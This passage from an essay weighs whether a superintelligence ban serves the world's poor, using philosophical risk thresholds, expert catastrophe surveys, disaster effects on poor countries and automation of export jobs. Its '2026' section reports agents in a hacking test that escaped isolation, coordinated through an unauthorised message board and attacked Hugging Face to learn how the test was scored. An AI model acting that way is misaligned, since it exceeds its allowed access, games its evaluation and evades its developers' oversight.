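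For the poor person, no risk is worth taking, since she could lose her life and has nothing to gain. The ex ante form would still let the rich person expose her to a 50 per cent chance of death, because the square root gives her interests too little extra weight to outweigh a gain of 70 to someone else. Using logarithms instead would lower the limit only to 40 per cent. A moderate priority for the poor therefore does little to protect a particular poor person who receives none of the benefits.

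She would not need an equal share to change her mind. At a 20 per cent risk, the gamble is in her interest if success raises her from 10 to more than 12.5, which could leave the rich person with nearly 107.5. At a 50 per cent risk, she would need more than 20. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposes that everyone exposed to the risk should receive some of the benefit as compensation, but the owners of AI may not pay it.

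### Principles that put the worst-off first

Some principles don't let large gains to the rich outweigh losses to the poor. The philosopher John Rawls proposed the best known of them, the difference principle, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls meant it for the institutions of a single society and declined to apply it globally, though other philosophers, such as Charles Beitz, have done so.

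If we apply this principle to what the poor person can expect, it permits a risk of up to 83 per cent when the gains are shared, but none when the rich take them. It is therefore the most favourable to speed of all the principles considered here in the first case, and among the least favourable in the second.

People often confuse the difference principle with maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In our example, a ban leaves the poor person at 10 and a catastrophe leaves everyone at 0, so maximin rules out the launch even if the risk of catastrophe is one in a million.

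Rawls thought maximin made sense only when the probabilities are unreliable, the other options could have intolerable outcomes, and the person choosing cares little about gains beyond the minimum she can guarantee herself. The first two conditions arguably hold for superintelligence. The third does not hold for a woman in extreme poverty, because the minimum a ban guarantees her is continued poverty.

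A ban also can't guarantee that she survives, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still kill everyone. The worst outcome is therefore the same with or without a ban, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

Other philosophers ask whether we could justify a risk to each person who bears it. T. M. Scanlon developed the leading version of this view, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. One simple application forbids any risk that worsens somebody's prospects. When the gains are shared, this rule limits the risk to 33 per cent, because above that the rich person does better under a ban. The rule can therefore protect the rich at the expense of the poor.

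Scanlon asks who has the strongest complaint, rather than giving everyone a veto. If the gains are shared and the risk is 50 per cent, the launch reduces the rich person's expected welfare from 40 to 30, while a ban denies the poor person a rise from 10 to 30. Her complaint is larger, and she is worse off to begin with, so she could reasonably reject the ban.

If the rich take the gains, the same risk halves the poor person's expected welfare from 10 to 5. A ban would deny the rich person a rise from 40 to 55. In welfare alone, the rich person's complaint is larger. But he would be asking her to risk her life to make him even better off, and it is hard to see how he could justify that to her. The majority vote that Häggström wants wouldn't answer her complaint either, if the majority expected to benefit and she did not.

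| Principle | Highest risk if both rise to 60 | Highest risk if only the rich gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain utilitarianism | 58% | 58% |
| Priority, ex ante | 62.5% | 52% |
| Priority, ex post | 39% | 30.5% |
| Priority, Fleurbaey's form | 62.5% | 52% |
| Difference principle, applied to expectations | 83% | None |
| Maximin, if a ban is safe | None | None |
| Nobody's prospects may worsen | 33% | None |

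### Whether "less to lose" makes poor lives cheaper

Saying that poor people have less to lose can sound like saying that their deaths matter less. In the example, plain utilitarianism does treat the poor person's death as a loss of 10 and the rich person's as a loss of 40. Square-root weighting reduces the ratio from 4:1 to 2:1, but still counts the rich person's death as the larger loss.

In the mid-1990s, economists contributing to a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change set a bad precedent by valuing a death in a rich country at ten or more times a death in a poor one. They based the values on what people could pay to avoid risks, and the governments of poorer countries protested.

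Bostrom could reply that he is describing what a poor person has reason to choose for herself. A patient in constant pain may accept a riskier operation than a healthy person would, and his doctors don't value his life less when they agree to it. The poor person's welfare figure is low because the world has treated her badly, and ignoring it would mean ignoring her reason for wanting change.

The reply works only while she both takes the risk and benefits from it. A planner who uses the low figure to justify risking her death for somebody else's gain is treating her life as worth less. One safeguard is to count every death as the same loss. If we set that loss at 40 for both people, the plain utilitarian limit for shared gains falls from 58 per cent to 47 per cent. This prevents her death from being counted as a smaller loss, but also makes it harder to justify a gamble that she might want.

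### Who the worst-off are

Bostrom groups the old, the sick and the poor together, but they are not always worst off in the same sense. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the moment, and people with the most urgent needs. A wealthy man of 85 with cancer may be worse off today than a healthy girl of eight in a poor village, and his need is more urgent, but he has already had far more over his life than she may ever get. If he counts as one of the worst-off, some of the extra weight that favours speed goes to rich people.

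The deaths of poor children matter much more when we consider whole lives. We found earlier that, to gain 20 extra years, the girl of eight (who has 62 years left) should accept a risk of at most 24 per cent, and a woman of 60 (who has 15) at most 57 per cent. The ex post form takes the square root of the total length of each possible life and averages the results, which lowers the limits to 17 and 54 per cent. The girl's limit falls further because a life that ends at eight is so short. The ex post form therefore strengthens the case for waiting where half of the poor are children.

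Even on the person-affecting view, children born before superintelligence arrives should also be counted, because they will exist whether or not it later goes wrong. If it arrives in ten years, they will include more than 400 million Africans. They will be the youngest people alive, so they will have the most years of life to lose.

It is harder to say what we owe people who would be born only if humanity survives. Imagine a girl who would be born into poverty in Niger 40 years from now under a ban. Launching superintelligence would have given her a better life if it succeeded, but prevented her from existing if it ended in catastrophe. If never existing is not bad for her, she has a complaint against the ban but none against the catastrophe, so counting her interests favours launching sooner. If never existing counts as welfare of 0, the catastrophe deprives her, and everyone in the generations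 after her, of all the welfare they would have had. There could be so many of these people that preventing extinction would justify almost any delay, as Bostrom concluded in 2003. Prioritarians have no agreed answer, and Alexandrie, like many who write about priority, avoids the problem by assuming that the same people exist whatever we do.

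## Assess how AI catastrophes would fall on poor countries

In the calculations so far, an AI catastrophe is a single event that kills everyone. AI could also help cause smaller disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack on banks or power stations, or a war that stops food exports. These could kill millions, and would probably kill a larger share of the poor than of the rich.

Extinction would kill a labourer in Bihar as well as the engineers who built the system, and no country could count on escaping a permanent loss of control. But the labourer, unlike the engineers, didn't choose to take the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on who was most vulnerable to 24 AI risks and who should deal with them. The experts named AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable,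 and gave developers, governments and regulators most of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because the people best placed to reduce the risks aren't those who would suffer most from them.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that contacted people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier the median was 5 per cent. A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more, as the commentator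 Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

Only about one in ten people invited to take the AI Impacts survey replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complaining that the previous round of the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences.

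In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different event, in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers that assume slow AI progress and those that assume rapid progress. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the answers that assume neither. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

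| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | 10%, no date set |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 0.1% by 2030, 0.9% by 2050, 2.4% by 2100 |
| AI experts, if progress is slow | The same | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
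| AI experts, if progress is rapid | The same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

These figures differ partly because the questions differ. The first row would include a takeover that left most people alive but not a pandemic that killed 15 per cent of people, and the other rows would do the reverse.

Some well-known researchers give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts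 the chance at about 50 per cent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). When a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents called the risk low, and others thought too little was known to give a number (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* describes the dispute over a synthetic plague, the most commonly discussed route to catastrophe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick a laboratory worker into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that one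 wrong temperature or one step out of order ruins the work, and that drug design would be easy otherwise. His point counts against today's models quickly producing a plague, but is weaker against a system that surpasses every living virologist, though even that system would need time and laboratories.

None of these estimates exactly matches p in the earlier calculations, which stood for the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives. Someone who gives 5 per cent by 2100 may be allowing for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, or that governments ban it first. The rapid scenario comes closest because its AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, while in the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant.

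The risk of catastrophe by 2100 differs by 8 percentage points between the two scenarios, but this isn't an estimate of the risk a ban would remove, because the institute didn't ask what a ban would do. The catastrophe it asked about also need not kill everyone. If it did, the full 8 points would count as extinction risk. If it killed a tenth of humanity, removing those 8 points would save as many lives as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.8 points, which is less than the 1.9 points a ten-year delay has to remove to break even.

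Dollar thresholds can also mislead. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm included any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad enough failure in New York's financial markets could exceed the dollar threshold without killing anyone. Malawi's whole economy produces less than $20 billion a year, so losing a full year's output would fall far short of $100 billion.

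### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's researchers didn't know it was happening, according to Insider.gr. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in the test joined the attack. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

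The incident shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate to break their developers' rules and attack a real company before anyone stops them. It doesn't show that they could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down, or done physical harm on a large scale. OpenAI contained them, and nobody is known to have died. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger himself says the risks from today's models remain low.

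People are also deliberately misusing AI. In June, Anthropic described attackers who used its chatbot, Claude, in increasingly complex stages of cyber operations, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. Such attacks are much less alarming than AI acting against humans on its own, but a central bank in a poor country is likely to face them sooner.

### Why smaller disasters hit the poor harder

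AI has not yet caused a disaster that killed millions, so the evidence consists of comparisons with pandemics, wars and disrupted trade rather than forecasts about AI.

In a pandemic, people in poor countries are more likely to die once infected, because they have fewer doctors and less medical oxygen, and many are already malnourished or ill. Christopher Murray and colleagues (2006) studied death records from the 1918 influenza and found that death rates varied more than thirtyfold between populations, with income explaining much of the difference. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96 per cent of them in developing countries. It would have killed about 1.1 per cent of the population in developing countries and 0.2 per cent in rich ones. Better antibiotics and vaccines since 1918 might change these numbers, but poor countries would probably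 get less of both.

The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Only 4 per cent of them were in low-income countries, which have about 9 per cent of the world's people. Their populations are young, and the virus mainly killed the old. But Andrew Levin and colleagues (2022) found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich country. A young population would give little protection against an engineered virus that killed young adults, as the 1918 influenza did.

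Many more people lost income than died. World Bank (2024) estimates, which use the old line of $2.15 a day, show extreme poverty rising from 8.9 per cent of the world's population in 2019 to 9.7 per cent in 2020, an increase of about 70 million people and the first rise in decades. The rate rose by 2.4 percentage points to 13 per cent in South Asia but fell in Latin America, mainly because Brazil's government sent cash to tens of millions of people. Most low-income countries couldn't afford anything similar. By the International Monetary Fund's count, governments in advanced economies had committed well over 10 per cent of a year's GDP to extra spending and tax relief by late 2021, compared with around 3 per cent in low-income countries. By 2022 poverty had fallen below its 2019 level in the more prosperous regions, but worldwide there were still 23 million more people in extreme poverty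 than in 2019.

A disruption to food trade can hurt a country that never bought food from the place where it began. *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) models the wheat trade between 170 countries. When a country in the model loses imports, it offsets the loss by cutting its own exports as far as it can. For example, if a country that mills flour loses 10 tonnes of Ukrainian wheat and normally sells 15 tonnes to a poorer neighbour, it now sells 5, and the neighbour bears the whole loss. In the worst-hit countries, most of the shortage comes from these indirect cuts. *International crop trade networks* (2019) uses a similar model for four crops, in which the cuts continue until they reach countries with no exports left to reduce. It finds that southern Africa depends mainly on American and Asian exporters.

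A poor country can import little relative to its GDP and still depend on imports for essential goods. Imports equal about 17 per cent of GDP in Nigeria and 18 per cent in Ethiopia, close to the American figure of 16, according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). These totals don't show which goods a country can't do without. Ethiopia imports its petrol and most of its fertiliser, so its farmers could suffer badly if trade were cut off.

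The most detailed famine models concern nuclear war, which puts soot into the upper atmosphere and cools the land. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) modelled a limited war between India and Pakistan. In the first year, reserves and trade largely make up for the lost harvests. By the fifth year, the supply of maize and wheat falls by more than 20% in 71 countries with 1.3 billion people, many of them already short of food. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) assumed that all food trade stops, and estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. In the largest war, Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves, while harvests collapse in Russia, Canada and much of Europe. The gap between rich and poor is therefore widest in moderate disasters, narrows as disasters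 get bigger, and disappears if humanity goes extinct.

Weak cyber defence is harder to measure, but a 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank is a good example. Hackers broke into the bank's network, ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion and got away with $81 million. A police investigator said the bank had no firewall and used cheap second-hand network equipment. AI could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent. Even people in a village without electricity could be harmed, because they may keep their savings in mobile money and depend on a district hospital that can't run without power.

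### What a ban would prevent

A ban that worked would mainly reduce the risk of extinction and loss of control. To do so, it would have to cover all relevant companies and governments, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes.

The smaller disasters could happen with much less capable AI. Under a ban on superintelligence, criminals could keep using permitted models to attack banks, and armies could keep building autonomous weapons. Even in the slow scenario, the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the Sanders and Casar bill and ControlAI's British draft could reduce misuse, because they also restrict certain dangerous AI capabilities.

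A rough sum shows how much each kind of harm matters to one person:

Risk of death ≈ chance of extinction + chance of smaller disaster × share of her country it kills

The table uses the 1918 figures, 1.1 per cent for poor countries and 0.2 per cent for rich ones. The chances themselves are invented.

| Case | Chance of extinction | Chance of pandemic | Risk to a poor person | Risk to a rich person |
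|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 5% | 10% | 5.11% | 5.02% |
| Enforced ban on superintelligence only | 1% | 10% | 1.11% | 1.02% |
| Enforced ban that also halves misuse | 1% | 5% | 1.06% | 1.01% |
| No extinction risk to begin with | 0% | 10% | 0.11% | 0.02% |

If the chance of extinction is even 1 per cent, extinction accounts for most of the poor person's risk of dying, and the ban's main benefit to her is the same as to everyone else. The last row is the relevant one for readers who think extinction is practically impossible. In that row, the poor person faces more than five times the rich person's risk, and a ban on superintelligence alone would do nothing to reduce it. The calculation leaves out hunger and lost income, and including them would give the smaller disasters more weight.

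### Whether poorer countries could build defences in time

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models. It then becomes cheaper, until anyone can download a model that has it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", because governments and companies can use it to repair software, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

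Optimists point out that a country can copy or buy many defences without inventing them. Airports around the world, including those in countries with weak governments, tightened security after the September 2001 attacks. If the few countries that make most synthetic DNA screened every order, everyone would be safer. Software fixes cost almost nothing to distribute.

Pessimists reply that the hardest defences to develop are hospitals, laboratories, engineers and trusted officials, and that these take decades to build up. If hackers shut down a power grid in a country with few electrical engineers, repairs could take far longer than in Germany. In the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who works on African development, notes that countries differ widely in their ability to respond to AI incidents. He thinks the Global South may suffer disproportionately from AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks.

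The optimists have the better case on software and DNA screening, and the pessimists on hospitals and power grids. The optimists also tend to overlook that harms can reach poor countries faster than benefits. A new vaccine may take 20 years to reach a village in Niger, but a virus can spread there without a supply chain, and a hacker abroad can attack Niger's banks as soon as he has the tools.

A ban could lengthen the buffer for abilities that don't exist yet. This would help poor countries only if somebody paid for defences during the extra years, and recent cuts in aid make that doubtful. Restrictions can also weaken defenders. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of its strongest models. Such an order keeps the models from foreign attackers, but it also prevents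 a bank in Nairobi from using them to find holes in its own software.

### Whether extinction is a rich-world worry

Some critics see fear of extinction as a preoccupation of comfortable people in rich countries and a distraction from the harm AI already does. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major made a version of this charge in 2023 in response to an open letter that called for a pause. They thought the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

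The charge has some force when it concerns priorities. More than one child in ten in Niger dies before the age of five. At the present worldwide rate, about 20 million small children will die by the end of 2030. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent. That means about 2.5 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, far fewer than the child deaths, and about 25 million if it kills everyone, which is roughly equal to them. Over longer periods, AI would account for more of the combined expected deaths, because the experts expect the risk to grow while child deaths have been falling.

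But the risk matters to the poor as well. Children in Niger would also die in a human extinction, and their families would suffer more than most in a smaller catastrophe. A ban would compete with aid for diplomats' time more than for money.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about it but no less worried about the immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is decent evidence about newspaper readers in two rich countries, but it is little guide to how aid ministries would respond, because their budgets are fixed and a new programme on AI may well replace an old one on malaria.

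Ohemeng-Boamah takes the danger seriously without asking for a ban. He calls apocalyptic claims unproven, but wants African governments to press the United Nations for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, independent safety tests, money for regulators and a formal say for countries without leading AI companies. He also wants governments to rehearse emergency measures, such as suspending a dangerous system.

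## Estimate what automation does to factory and service exports

Even without causing a disaster, advanced AI could hurt poor countries by doing the work they now sell to the rest of the world. Most countries that have escaped mass poverty since 1960 started by exporting goods made with cheap labour. If a ban held back the machines that would replace that labour, it might let other countries follow the same route. But AI that the ban would still allow can already do some of this work, so the ban would protect fewer jobs than its supporters may hope.

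### How exports reduced poverty

A farm worker who moves to a factory usually produces more straight away, because she has machines and steady orders. Her employer learns from foreign buyers, and workers take what they learn to other firms. As fewer people look for farm work, employers have to pay more. Exports matter because people in a poor country can't afford everything its factories could make.

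Bangladesh had almost no garment exports in 1979, when a new company called Desh sent about 130 workers to South Korea for training. Most of them left within a few years to start or join rival firms. Garment exports grew from about $32 million in 1983–84 to about $39 billion in 2024–25, around four-fifths of the country's goods exports. The industry employs about four million people, most of them women. Its legal minimum wage roughly doubled after inflation between 2006 and 2023, but only to about $113 a month. The share of Bangladeshis living on less than $2.15 a day fell from 42 per cent in 1991 to 5 per cent in 2022. Better harvests, smaller families and money from migrants abroad also contributed, and nobody knows exactly how much of the fall was due to garments.

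Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, recall that advisers once told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice. Rice was then its comparative advantage, meaning the good it could produce while giving up the least of other goods. The government chose to develop industry instead. South Korea and its neighbours began with simple goods that needed cheap labour, then moved on to more complex ones as their firms learned.

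The first factory jobs in a country are often bad. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon (2018) worked with five Ethiopian firms that chose new workers by lottery from nearly 1,000 applicants. Most of those hired left within months, and on average they earned no more than the applicants who lost the lottery and had more serious health problems. The large gains in East Asia came from decades of rising productivity, so a poor country that loses its export industry early loses much more than the first few years' wages.

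### Fewer factory jobs, and sooner

The factory route to growth was narrowing long before ChatGPT. As a country gets richer, the share of its workers in factories usually rises, peaks and then falls as people move into services. In premature deindustrialisation, this fall begins while the country is still much poorer than the early industrial countries were when theirs began.

Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, studied 42 countries from around 1950 to 2012. After allowing for income and population, he found that the share of workers in manufacturing was 11.7 percentage points lower after 2000 than before 1960. Since 1990, that share has peaked at about a third of the income at which it peaked in earlier countries. Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked at incomes of around $14,000 per person in 1990 dollars, while India and many African countries seem to have peaked at around $700.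 Asia largely escaped the trend, while Latin America did worst. Most of sub-Saharan Africa also deindustrialized, though it had little industry to begin with.

Rodrik thinks trade did more of the damage in poor countries than new machines in their own factories. A small country has to accept the world price for its shirts or shoes. If its factories become more productive, they can sell more at that price and hire more people. If foreign factories become more productive and the world price falls, its own factories shrink. In his model of a small country that trades freely, the share of workers in factories rises only if:

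Productivity growth in factories − productivity growth elsewhere > yearly fall in the price of factory goods

Suppose robots in China reduce the price of clothing by 4 per cent a year relative to everything else a poor country produces, and productivity in the rest of that country's economy grows by 1 per cent a year. Its clothing factories must then raise their productivity by more than 5 per cent a year to increase their share of jobs. A country can therefore lose factory jobs because of robots abroad, even if it uses none itself.

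Later data are a little more encouraging. Hagen Kruse and colleagues extended the figures to 2018 and found that manufacturing's share of jobs had risen again in much of sub-Saharan Africa. However, most of the new jobs were in small informal firms, which seldom export. Rethink Priorities similarly notes that productivity gains in poor countries' manufacturing since 1990 have mostly stayed within a few formal firms.

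### What robots have done so far

A robot in a rich country doesn't have to be cheaper than a worker in a poor one to take her job. Suppose five sewing machine operators can make 50 shirts an hour. They cost their employer $1 an hour each in Dhaka and $20 an hour each in Ohio, so a shirt takes 10 cents of labour in Dhaka and $2 in Ohio. The difference of $1.90 easily pays for freight and tariffs. Now suppose a robot that does the same work costs $10 an hour to run in Ohio, or 20 cents a shirt. Dhaka is still cheaper, but only by 10 cents, so a buyer who pays more than that for shipping and tariffs would save money by moving the order to Ohio. (All these numbers are invented.)

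Economists call moving production back to rich countries reshoring. In 2016 and 2017 the German company Adidas opened two highly automated shoe factories, one in Germany and one in the United States. According to Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, together they could make 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with about 160 workers each, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical Asian factory. But Adidas closed both by 2020 and moved some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia. Cloth is also hard for robots to handle because it stretches and folds, so they were welding cars for decades before they could reliably sew a shirt.

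The best evidence of harm comes from Mexico, whose factories assemble many goods for the United States. Faber compared local areas between 1990 and 2015 by how many American robots competed with their export workers. He estimated this from each area's export industries in 1990, how many robots the same industries later adopted in the United States, and how much those American industries relied on Mexican imports. Events in Mexico might have led American firms to buy robots, so he used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the technology's effect.

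In an area with average exposure to American robots, the share of people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without them. That comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs across Mexico, with the largest losses among machine operators with little schooling. Exports and the number of exporting factories also fell, which supports reshoring as the explanation. Faber notes, though, that some of the effect may come from factories that never moved to Mexico rather than from factories that left.

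Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) found less harm in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, which also studied Mexican areas, but from 2004 to 2014. They estimate that one more robot per thousand American workers reduces growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. The actual increase over the decade was about half a robot per thousand workers, so the implied effect is around 3 per cent. They found no effect on the total number of people in paid work, perhaps because workers who lost factory jobs found other jobs nearby.

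Robots can also increase trade. When a rich-country factory cuts its costs, it sells more and may need more parts from poorer countries. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, compared many countries and industries and found that rich countries with more robots imported more from poorer countries in the same industry, and that their exports to those countries grew even more. The economists think robots in rich countries may eventually raise wages in poorer ones. But Faber points out that when these economists looked at the United States alone, they found no rise in imports.

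The job losses in Mexico were small, well under 1% over 25 years. Mexican workers earn several times as much as Bangladeshi ones, though, so the result may not apply to Bangladesh. All these studies also concern ordinary industrial robots, which repeat set movements. They don't show what would happen if AI produced cheap robots that could handle cloth, pack boxes and learn a new task in an afternoon.

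Export jobs can also disappear without orders moving elsewhere. Bangladesh had about 3.6 million garment workers in 2009–10, when it exported $12.5 billion of clothing, or roughly 290 workers for every million dollars. By 2024–25 it had about 100 workers for every million dollars. Higher prices and better clothes account for some of the change, but new knitting and cutting machines also reduced the number of workers needed. The next country to build a clothing export industry will probably get fewer jobs from the same sales than Bangladesh did.

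The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites an estimate that Bangladesh's garment industry could lose 60 per cent of its jobs by 2030. The industry still employed about four million people in 2025, so losses on that scale would have to happen extremely fast.

### Call centres and software

Some economists hoped that poor countries could skip factories and export services instead. India's technology industry earned about $283 billion in the financial year to March 2025, $224 billion of it from exports, and employed about 5.8 million people, according to its trade body, Nasscom. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourced office work brought in about $38 billion in 2024 and employed 1.8 million people. The industry expected to reach $40 billion in revenue and 1.9 million jobs in 2025.

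These industries employ about one Indian worker in a hundred and fewer than one Filipino worker in twenty. Most of the workers have been to college, so few are among the global poor. Their wages also support relatives, drivers, cooks and builders who may be poor. Rodrik doubts that services can replace factories as a way out of poverty. Software and finance can raise productivity quickly and sell abroad, but they need skilled staff. The services that hire people with little schooling, such as street trading, mostly sell to neighbours who are also poor.

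Today's AI already affects this work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. That could help a country whose workers are new to the job. But if the number of requests stays the same, the company needs 13 per cent fewer hours of work.

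Companies have also tried replacing the workers completely. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Klarna began hiring people again the next year because service quality had suffered.

Hiring in India's technology industry has weakened, though AI isn't the only reason. The industry added about 450,000 jobs in the 2022 financial year, 60,000 in 2024 and 126,000 in 2025, according to Nasscom. Much of the drop came before companies used AI widely, as the pandemic boom in technology ended and clients cut their budgets. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch, not to savings from AI. The company's workforce fell from about 613,000 in June 2025 to 582,000 in December.

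The World Bank's October 2025 review of South Asia's economies provides more direct evidence. It found that since the launch of ChatGPT, job advertisements had fallen by about 20 per cent in the occupations AI could most easily replace, relative to other occupations. Fewer advertisements don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, and the fall may reflect over-hiring for office work during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing workers, we would expect recruitment to fall first, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

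Rethink Priorities worries about workers and firms that are just starting out. They used to begin with data entry, simple coding and routine customer calls before moving on to better-paid services. Preparing data for AI companies has created some new jobs, but they are mostly insecure and badly paid, and rarely lead to better ones.

### A cost comparison for one task

To see whether AI threatens a particular export job, we can compare the cost of one finished task. AI is cheaper if:

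Price of AI per task < worker's full hourly cost ÷ tasks she finishes in an hour

The full cost of employing a worker includes the office, equipment, supervisors and training as well as her wage, and leaving these out makes her look much cheaper than she is. The cost of using AI should also include the software and the person who corrects the model's errors, as well as the price of running the model.

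If a routine customer query takes eight minutes, a worker can resolve 7.5 an hour. Intercom, an American software company, has advertised an AI agent at $0.99 for each query it resolves. The table's second AI price is a guess at what a cheaper competitor might charge, and the workers' costs are rough assumptions.

| Where the worker is | Full cost per hour | Cost per query | Cheaper when AI costs $0.99 | Cheaper when AI costs $0.25 |
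|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30 | $4.00 | AI | AI |
| Philippines | $9 | $1.20 | AI | AI |
| A poorer country new to the industry | $4 | $0.53 | Worker | AI |

At $0.99, AI is cheaper than any worker who costs more than about $7.40 an hour. At $0.25, that threshold falls to about $1.90. If the price fell to $0.10, a call centre would have to keep its full cost below $0.75 an hour to compete, barely enough to pay for a computer and an internet connection. A new exporter with low wages can undercut AI at today's prices, but probably won't be able to for long.

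Most call centres also get harder queries. Suppose AI can resolve only the routine 60 per cent, and the rest take a person 18 minutes each. Without AI, the average query takes 12 minutes and costs $1.80 in the Philippines. If the client buys AI for the routine queries at $0.99 each, the average cost falls to $1.67, a saving of 7 per cent. A few angry customers could easily cancel out that saving, so many clients might not switch. If they do, the call centre loses 40 per cent of its hours. If AI costs $0.25 a query instead, the client saves 32 per cent and the workers still lose 40 per cent of their hours. The number of queries would have to rise by two-thirds to restore those hours.

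### Why the poorest countries look safe

AI seems to threaten few jobs in the poorest countries. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that generative AI could do some of the tasks in about 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries, but only 11 per cent in low-income ones. Chatbots mostly do office work, while most people in poor countries farm, trade, build or look after others.

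These figures measure tasks that AI could affect, not jobs it will eliminate, and they cover only jobs that people have now. The maize farmer's daughter might have worked in a call centre or a clothing factory in 2040. If buyers turn to machines before anyone builds one in Malawi, statistics won't count that lost opportunity. Many young people are in her position. The IMF estimates that sub-Saharan Africa needs about 15 million new jobs a year to keep up with its growing population.

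People who do lose work in poor countries also have less to fall back on. The Center for Global Development contrasts them with workers in Germany, where the state helps pay for retraining and supports the unemployed. A clothing worker in Dhaka is more likely to go back to her village or sell food in the street.

### Whether cheap labour keeps its value

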